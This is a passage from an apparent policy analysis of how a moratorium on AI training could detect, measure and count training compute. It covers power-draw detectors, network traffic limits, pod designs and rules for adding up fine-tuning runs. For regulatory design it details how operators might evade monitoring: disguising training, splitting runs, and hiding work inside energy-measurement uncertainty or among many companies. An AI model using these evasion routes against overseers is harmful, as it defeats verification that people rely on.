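In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and built a detector that follows it as its speed changes. If the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found it in at least 96% of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1%. It needed only two power readings a second. The strongest disguise they tried hid the training in up to 73% of periods, but monitoring for a whole day still caught 87% of those runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took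 93% more compute to reach the same result.

The simulation provides much less evidence about small jobs. The main training run used 90% of the peak power for AI work. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest, so each fine-tuning job used 1.25%. These small jobs continued in the background when the simulation replaced the main run with inference, and the researchers set the detector to ignore them.

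A job on a single chip produces an even fainter power signal, because the chip never has to pause for other machines. Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that the rhythm of training changed its power draw by only about 0.4%. A building meter would have little chance of detecting the insurer's job from such a small change.

### Limiting traffic between machines

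A verifier could restrict the connections between machines so that large training runs become too slow to finish, rather than look for signs of training. In July 2026, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin published an experiment with MIRI on two servers, each with two A100s. Training across both servers sent about 1 gigabyte per second between them on average, while serving sent about 10 kilobytes per second, or 100,000 times less.

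The proposed limit was 1 megabyte per second. Summarizing text, generating images and generating short videos all stayed below it, although image generation came close at about 700 kilobytes per second. A training method designed to communicate less cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the training was still clearly distinguishable from serving.

If an operator split a fine-tuning job for a 70-billion-parameter model across two servers under the same limit, sending the gradients for one step of full fine-tuning would take 39 hours, so a job of 300 steps would take about 16 months. With a rank-16 adapter, each step would need about seven minutes of communication, and the 300 steps could finish in a day and a half. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, which was enough for reinforcement learning in the Thinking Machines experiment, has about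 6 megabytes of gradients, which would take six seconds to send.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that limits like theirs may not work for LoRA or reinforcement learning, and that they do not stop small training jobs that stay inside a cluster. Their prototype also relied on the operator's own software to take the measurements, and it ran on hardware much smaller and slower than a real serving cluster.

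Loading a model onto a server also exceeds the limit, so honest operators would need an exception. MIRI suggests that a trusted server could check the weights before passing them on. Operators would use this exception constantly where customers' adapters change throughout the day, so it would be important for inspectors to check which adapters arrive under it.

### Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design

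Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes that an operator divide its chips into groups called pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. In the main example, a pod has 72 GPUs and serves a model with 6 trillion parameters. Each pod could send and receive at most 125 megabytes per second, and a router would assign requests to pods at random, so that pods could not easily work together on one training run.

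A new model ten times that size, with 60 trillion parameters, would not fit in one pod. Training it would require the combined memory of 36 to 71 pods, which would have to exchange data constantly through slow connections. Lucid Computing estimates that this would make training at least 350 times less efficient, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. The company produced these estimates with an AI research tool. It had not yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it.

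The penalty does not apply to adapters for models that already fit in a pod. The design document's claims exclude fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one pod, as well as training any new model small enough to fit in one. The document leaves all of these to a later phase that would use recomputation. Under its assumptions about speed, one pod could reach MIRI's approval threshold in just under 10 hours and MIRI's post-training cap in about four days, without exchanging training data with another pod.

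Serving existing adapters would need little change, according to Lucid Computing, but fine-tuning inside a pod would become much harder because pods are supposed to accept only inference requests. The restrictions would affect honest customers more, since they would have to move their fine-tuning elsewhere, while a company could still break the rules by secretly training inside a pod.

### From detecting training to measuring it

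If an agreement permits the insurer's job, the verifier has to measure training as well as detect it. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should permit some small or narrow training runs, and that monitoring must then confirm that only approved work is running.

Most detectors are poorly suited to this. A five-second recording of the insurer's job could look the same as five seconds from a run a thousand times longer. Kimpson and colleagues say their building meter would also detect permitted fine-tuning but could not measure how large each run was. The reference method has a different problem, because its recordings of normal work would have to include permitted training. In Kimpson's experiment, once full fine-tuning made up 7% of those recordings, the system no longer flagged any of a separate fine-tuning run.

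The length of a detected job gives a rough upper limit on the compute it used. If a detector finds 16 H100s training for 15 minutes, they did at most 1.4e19 FLOP at their rated 16-bit speed, a little over three times what the insurer's full fine-tuning job uses. But the limit holds only if the detector finds all the training, and it is most likely to miss disguised adapter jobs.

Total energy use might seem a better measure, since every operation takes some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter would fail to rule out. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter can measure. As a share of the chip's capacity, the hidden work could be as much as

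(h × (e₁ − e₀) + b) ÷ c

Here h is the share of capacity that declared work uses. The most and least energy a declared operation might need are e₁ and e₀, c is the least a hidden operation might need, and b allows for uncertainty about the energy the chip uses apart from calculation. The hidden work must also fit into the time left over. For an A100 whose declared work uses 42% of its capacity, the measured values give

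(0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

The meter therefore could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity, a worst case that a real chip may not reach. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without raising total energy use above what honest work could explain.

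Extra information narrows the range considerably. Each row of the table keeps the conditions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows besides the power draw | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs when rerun at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations need at least as much energy as those in two tested examples | 0.071 |
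| That the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

The lowest figure depends on strong assumptions. No method for confirming the clock speed is ready yet, and hidden work could need less energy than the tested examples. The measurements also came from individual chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out how the uncertainty adds up across a data center.

Even 5.9% of capacity is enough for many small jobs. An A100 can do about 2.7e19 operations a day at its rated 16-bit speed, and 5.9% of that is 1.6e18. An operator could hide the insurer's full fine-tuning job on three A100s in a day. If the same share applied to 1,000 chips, the operator could hide enough work to reach MIRI's approval threshold in about six days and its post-training cap in about two months.

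Even an exact energy measurement would not show whose training it was. The counters and power sensors record nothing about the data or the weights. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that a hundred customers' training jobs could look the same as one training run split into a hundred pieces. To tell them apart, the verifier would need records of the jobs themselves.

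## How a small-training allowance could be counted

Even with complete records, a verifier has to decide which jobs to add together. Suppose one developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model a hundred times in a row, using 9.9e21 FLOP each time and starting from the weights the previous run produced. Suppose also that a cloud provider fine-tunes models for 2,000 unrelated customers, using 4.2e18 FLOP per job, the same as the insurer's job.

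The developer's runs total 9.9e23 FLOP, nearly ten times the post-training cap in MIRI's draft, and train the model on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The customers' jobs total 8.4e21 FLOP, less than a single developer run. An allowance for small training should stop the developer's runs and permit the customers' jobs, but every one of these runs and jobs is below the draft's approval threshold of 1e22 FLOP.

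### What MIRI's draft adds together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has no clause that adds up the compute of successive runs. Its training article bans "any training run" above one limit and "any post-training run" above another. The commentary on its definitions instead applies the limits to "the total operations used to train an AI". That wording would cover the developer's series of runs, but it appears only in the commentary.

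A few other provisions come close to forbidding split training runs. The rules on chips forbid operators to split a cluster to escape monitoring, but they do not forbid splitting a run. The research restrictions cover training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", which would hardly apply to a developer who saves the weights and resumes training the next day. Inspectors may check the total chip usage of each declared cluster, but that total does not show which models were trained. A government could also appeal to the opening article, which forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but it would then have to argue about the combined effect of the runs instead of citing a numerical limit.

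The definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings and keeps the best. A hundred parallel trials of 9.9e21 FLOP each could therefore count as one run of 9.9e23 FLOP, even if the developer threw away 99 of them. But a hundred successive updates might count as a hundred separate runs, although all of them contribute to the final model.

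The Coalition Technical Body could correct this without a formal amendment, because it can propose changes to technical definitions, subject to the Executive Council's veto. It would also have to require a log of runs below 1e22 FLOP, because the draft requires no record of them and inspectors would have nothing to add up.

### Five units of account

The table applies five possible units to the two sets of records, counting only training done after the moratorium begins.

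| Unit | The developer's 100 runs | The 2,000 customer jobs | Way around it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 9.9e21 each | 4.2e18 each | Stop and restart | Compute of each run |
| Model lineage | 9.9e23 | 4.2e18 per customer's model, or 8.4e21 for the family | Train a new model on the old one's answers | Hashes of the weights before and after each run |
| Operator | 9.9e23 | 8.4e21 for the provider | Divide the work among companies | Ownership and contracts |
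| Facility | 9.9e23 at one site | 8.4e21 at one site | Divide the work among sites | Chip-hours and what they were for |
| Period | 9.9e21 a month, at one run a month | 8.4e21, if all fall in one month | Go slowly | Dates of all jobs |

Applying the allowance to each training run separately requires the least paperwork and stops a developer from exceeding it in a single run, but it doesn't catch a developer who splits the training into a series of smaller runs. Counting runs less than a month apart as one would help a little, but the developer could wait a month between runs.

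Counting by lineage works much better against the developer. The second run would bring the total to 1.98e22 FLOP, so it would need approval, and the eleventh would push the total past the post-training cap. For the customers, the result depends on whether the total covers all models derived from the base model or only a single line of descent.

With a family total, another 381 customer jobs would take the provider over the approval threshold, even though each customer's model had changed no more than before. Open models would use up their allowance quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, noted that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. At 4.2e18 FLOP each, these would total 3.4e23 FLOP, more than three times MIRI's cap, from the work of thousands of unconnected people.

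A line-of-descent total adds up only the training between the original model and one version of it. The insurer's total stays at 4.2e18 FLOP whatever other customers do. If the provider merged all 2,000 updates into one model, that model's total would be 8.4e21 FLOP. The verifier could check these totals by storing a hash of the weights before and after each run, along with the compute used. It could then trace any model in service back to one that existed when the moratorium began, and ask the operator to explain any gap in the chain.

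Counting by operator would catch a developer who spread the same effort over several models, but it would work badly for cloud companies. If the provider's 2,000 customers each ordered a new job every month, the provider would use 1.0e23 FLOP in a year and exceed the cap, though no customer would have used more than about 5e19 FLOP. Counting each job against the customer would avoid this, but the developer could then set up a hundred companies and have each pay for one run.

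A facility total is the easiest to check physically, because inspectors can compare it with the number of chips and the power they draw. On 1,000 H100s at 30% of their rated speed, the developer's series would take 39 days and the customers' jobs less than eight hours. But about 236,000 customer jobs would add up to the same total as the series, and a developer who divided the series among ten sites would use 9.9e22 FLOP at each, just under the cap. A facility total is more useful as a check on the lineage records, since the training declared for all the models at a site should match the training done on its chips.

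A time limit has to be combined with one of the other units. An allowance of 1e22 FLOP a month for each line of descent would stretch the developer's series to more than eight years. The limit should cover any 30-day period, because with calendar months the developer could do one run on January 31 and another on February 1. A monthly limit would only slow the series, and stopping it would require a limit on the lifetime total.

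Counting a model's total training compute over its lifetime need not restrict a small service that learns continually. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million tokens of conversation a day would take six and a half years to reach 1e22 FLOP and 65 years to reach 1e23.

### How nuclear inspectors add up small amounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. The agency calls it abrupt diversion if a state takes that amount in a short time, and protracted diversion if the state takes it a little at a time over an accounting period. Inspectors have to guard against both because either would give the state enough material for a bomb.

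Nuclear inspectors look for protracted diversion by adding what came in to the opening stock, subtracting what went out and comparing the result with the closing stock. Any difference is called material unaccounted for, and it may be due to theft or only to measurement error. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 8 kilograms.

A verifier could balance a data center's chip-hours in a similar way, subtracting declared serving, declared training and idle time from the total available. Measurement error would be much the same problem. A thousand H100s running at 30% of their rated speed do about 9.4e24 FLOP in a year. If the accounts balanced to within 1%, up to 9.4e22 FLOP could be unexplained, enough to hide nine of the developer's runs. Inspectors can also reweigh plutonium, but they can't remeasure past computation. Model weights do last,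 which is a reason to keep accounts for each model as well as each data center.

### Fine-tuning and reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for loopholes in the EU's AI Act and in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that required reports on models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP and that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They describe a developer who has a model below the compute threshold and fine-tunes it heavily on general data instead of training a larger model from scratch. The two training runs together might exceed the threshold even though neither does alone.

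One proposal is to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The proposal avoids simply adding up all fine-tuning, on the grounds that regulators could not keep track of so many small jobs.

The percentage comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They estimate that measured loss varies by about 1%, so a fall of 2% is the smallest they would trust. The compute needed for that is

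0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

If the developer's model had taken as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, 15% would be about 4.5e23 FLOP, and the series would pass it on the 46th run. None of the customers would come close. But 4.5e23 FLOP is four and a half times MIRI's post-training cap, and a test based on general loss doesn't capture large gains in one subject, like s1's in mathematics. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite research in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute greatly improved a model. A moratorium could adopt the rule for adding jobs together with a much lower percentage.

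They also estimate that distillation and two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. In kickstarting, a trained model teaches a new one, which can go on to surpass it. Reincarnation uses earlier models to speed up reinforcement learning. One kickstarted system matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, while the best distilled models in another comparison saved 60%, a factor of two and a half.

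They suggest that regulators either divide the threshold by ten for any model made by distillation, or cover the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold. In MIRI's draft, dividing by ten would lower the approval threshold to 1e21 FLOP. That would cover each of the developer's runs if they used distillation, but s1 would still be more than 200 times below the threshold. The teacher rule would cover s1 if its Gemini teacher took more than 1e24 FLOP to train, which seems likely. It would also cover an insurer's model trained on a few practice letters written by a chatbot that large.

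Developers can also add new, untrained weights to a trained model and train the enlarged version, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Here too, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold by the same percentage. With a 76% saving, MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP for new models would fall to 2.4e23 FLOP.

Their last proposal is to count extra inference compute as an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 1e24 FLOP and used that way would count as a 1e26 FLOP model. During a moratorium, an operator could then break a training limit just by running an old model with more compute per answer.

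### California's rule and counting a model's whole history

California's SB 53 counts successive runs together toward its threshold of 1e26 FLOP. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the compute used for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also reads this as a cumulative total.

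The law would therefore count the developer's hundred runs together with the training of the base model. It leaves some questions open for a moratorium. It does not mention synthetic data, make clear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must include the original developer's compute, or state how large a modification has to be to count as material.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a separate limit of 3e25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a California Assembly analysis. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could have started with a model trained with just under 1e26 FLOP and fine-tuned it past that amount, and the fine-tuning would not have counted.

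SB 53 includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control, when it tests whether the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A moratorium that counted training by operator could pool affiliates' compute in the same way. This would prevent a developer from gaining extra allowances by setting up a hundred companies, unless those companies had truly separate owners.

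One proposal on an online forum would go much further, counting all the computation in a model's causal history since September 2021. That includes the base model, any model that generated some of the training data, and any models that contributed to those. Developers would not have to trace data that provably existed before that date. The proposal also weights operations by number format, so a 16-bit multiplication counts 1.2 times as much as an 8-bit one.

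This would close the distillation loophole, because a student model's total would include its teacher's. But it would leave almost no allowance for existing models. An adapter for DeepSeek-V3 would start with a total of about 3e24 FLOP, which is above every limit in MIRI's draft. Much of the text written since 2022 also comes from AI, so the total for a new model trained on recent web pages could include the compute of many systems its developer had never used.

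Starting the count on the day the moratorium begins would solve both problems. But it would also let developers use any older model as a teacher and count only the compute for generating its answers, which was small for s1. A separate limit on training with a stronger model's answers would address this more directly than counting a model's whole history.

### Rollouts, synthetic data and failed runs

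If the count left out rollouts, the developer's series could use much more compute than the records showed. If the developer used reinforcement learning and generated ten rollouts for every one used in training, a run with 9.9e21 FLOP of training would need another 3.3e22 FLOP for generation. A hundred such runs would total 4.3e24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's training, while the records would show 9.9e23. The European Commission's rule of counting discarded samples would add the missing compute to the total.

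Conversations with customers are harder to classify, because the model would have generated its answers anyway. The AI Act's explanatory text counts synthetic data and fine-tuning meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which is hard to apply to a product that keeps learning from its users after deployment. One workable rule would be to count the compute used to generate an answer only if that answer is later used in training. With full fine-tuning, this would add a third to the compute used to train on those answers.

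Synthetic data can also pass between companies. If only the company that generated the data had to count the compute, a developer could avoid counting it by buying rollouts from a partner. The compute used to generate the data should count toward the total for each line of descent that uses the data. Facility records would still include that compute only once, at the facility where the chips ran.

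Failed runs should count toward the facility's total but not toward the surviving model's lineage total. Suppose the developer's hundred runs all start from the same base model, and the developer keeps only the best result. The surviving model's lineage total should be 9.9e21 FLOP, the amount of training it has had. The other 99 runs should still count toward the facility's total, or the developer could hide real training by labeling it as failed. The developer also learns from them which data and settings work, which is a reason to review a large search even though most of its weights are discarded. When a crash forces an operator to repeat part of a run, the lost work should likewise count only toward the facility's total.

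### How efficiency gains loosen the allowance

A fixed compute allowance permits more capability as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years an allowance of C can produce results that would have required C × gᵗ at the start.

Scher and Thiergart use a g of about 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6. It places 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The table shows how these rates would affect MIRI's approval threshold of 1e22 FLOP.

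| Years after the limit is set | Equivalent at threefold a year | Equivalent at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3e22 | 6e22 |
| 2 | 9e22 | 3.6e23 |
| 3 | 2.7e23 | 2.2e24 |

A run that needed no approval would match a run at today's post-training cap after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or 25 months at the threefold rate. After two years, the developer's whole series would be equivalent to 8.9e24 FLOP at the threefold rate and 3.6e25 FLOP at the sixfold rate.

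Better methods also make small clusters more powerful. If efficiency triples each year, in two years two H100s could do what 16 can do now, and MIRI's draft leaves 16 unmonitored. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the computation a dollar buys also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With both gains combined, a fixed budget would go nearly four times as far each year.

These rates describe how much less compute newer models need for the same general performance, and they may not apply to fine-tuning. Ho and colleagues summarize each model's ability in a single number, but a customer job might improve one skill much faster or slower than the average. Progress also comes in jumps, and MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

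A moratorium that restricted research should slow these gains. But new methods would be hardest to notice within the small-training allowance, because under the draft, inspectors check code only for runs above 1e22 FLOP.

The limit could be lowered as methods improve. To keep the same effect after two years, 1e22 FLOP would have to fall to 1.1e21 at the threefold rate or 2.8e20 at the sixfold rate. Both limits are still far above the compute used in the insurer's job, but if the limit kept falling, a job of that size would need approval after about seven years at the threefold rate, or a little over four at the sixfold rate.

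An automatic schedule would be simple, but it would hurt customers if progress slowed. Regular reviews could follow the evidence more closely. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Reviewers under a moratorium could also test what permitted training runs achieve.

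### Limits on rank, methods, purpose and merging

An allowance could also restrict the kind of change a customer makes, for instance by limiting adapter rank. One of the developer's 9.9e21-FLOP runs could train a LoRA adapter on about 35 billion tokens, roughly 85 times as much text as a rank-16 adapter could memorize by Thinking Machines' estimate. But a rank limit would do little to restrict reinforcement learning, which has produced a large gain in mathematics by training only 13 weights.

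The limit would also have to apply to all successive updates to a model combined, because a hundred merged adapters of rank 16 can change a matrix by up to rank 1,600. Inspectors could compare the final weights with the original ones, but merging rounds each weight slightly, and these errors can make even a rank-16 change appear to have full rank. Inspectors would find it easier to require operators to keep adapters in separate files and to check the file sizes.

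A list of approved methods would be practical for cloud services, because thousands of customers use the same training program. The verifier could approve the program once and let customers supply only the data. All 2,000 customer jobs would pass, but so would the developer's hundred runs if they used the same program, so the list would not limit the amount of training. It would mainly help by slowing the efficiency gains that let developers achieve more within the compute limit, provided it applied below 1e22 FLOP as well as above.

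Limits based on the purpose of training are harder to enforce. MIRI's draft encourages research for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance general abilities. Writing the insurer's claim letters is plainly a narrow use. A coding assistant also serves one profession, but better programming could speed up AI research. Customers could also misstate the purpose of their training jobs.

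A ban on merging customer updates into the shared model would keep the 2,000 jobs separate, so that no model received more than 4.2e18 FLOP of training. Customers would lose little, because each would still have its own adapter, but the provider could no longer improve the shared model from everyone's use. The ban would have to cover pooled data as well as merged weights, since Cursor trains one model on many users' sessions without merging any adapters.

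The verifier could enforce both parts of the rule by requiring the hash of the shared weights to stay the same. This would stop the developer's series at the first run that changed those weights. The developer might instead leave the shared weights alone and load a hundred adapters at once, which has the same effect as merging them into the shared weights, so the rule would also need to limit the total rank of the adapters that serve any one request. Safety fixes to the shared model would need an exception, and the compute for each fix should count toward that model's lineage account.
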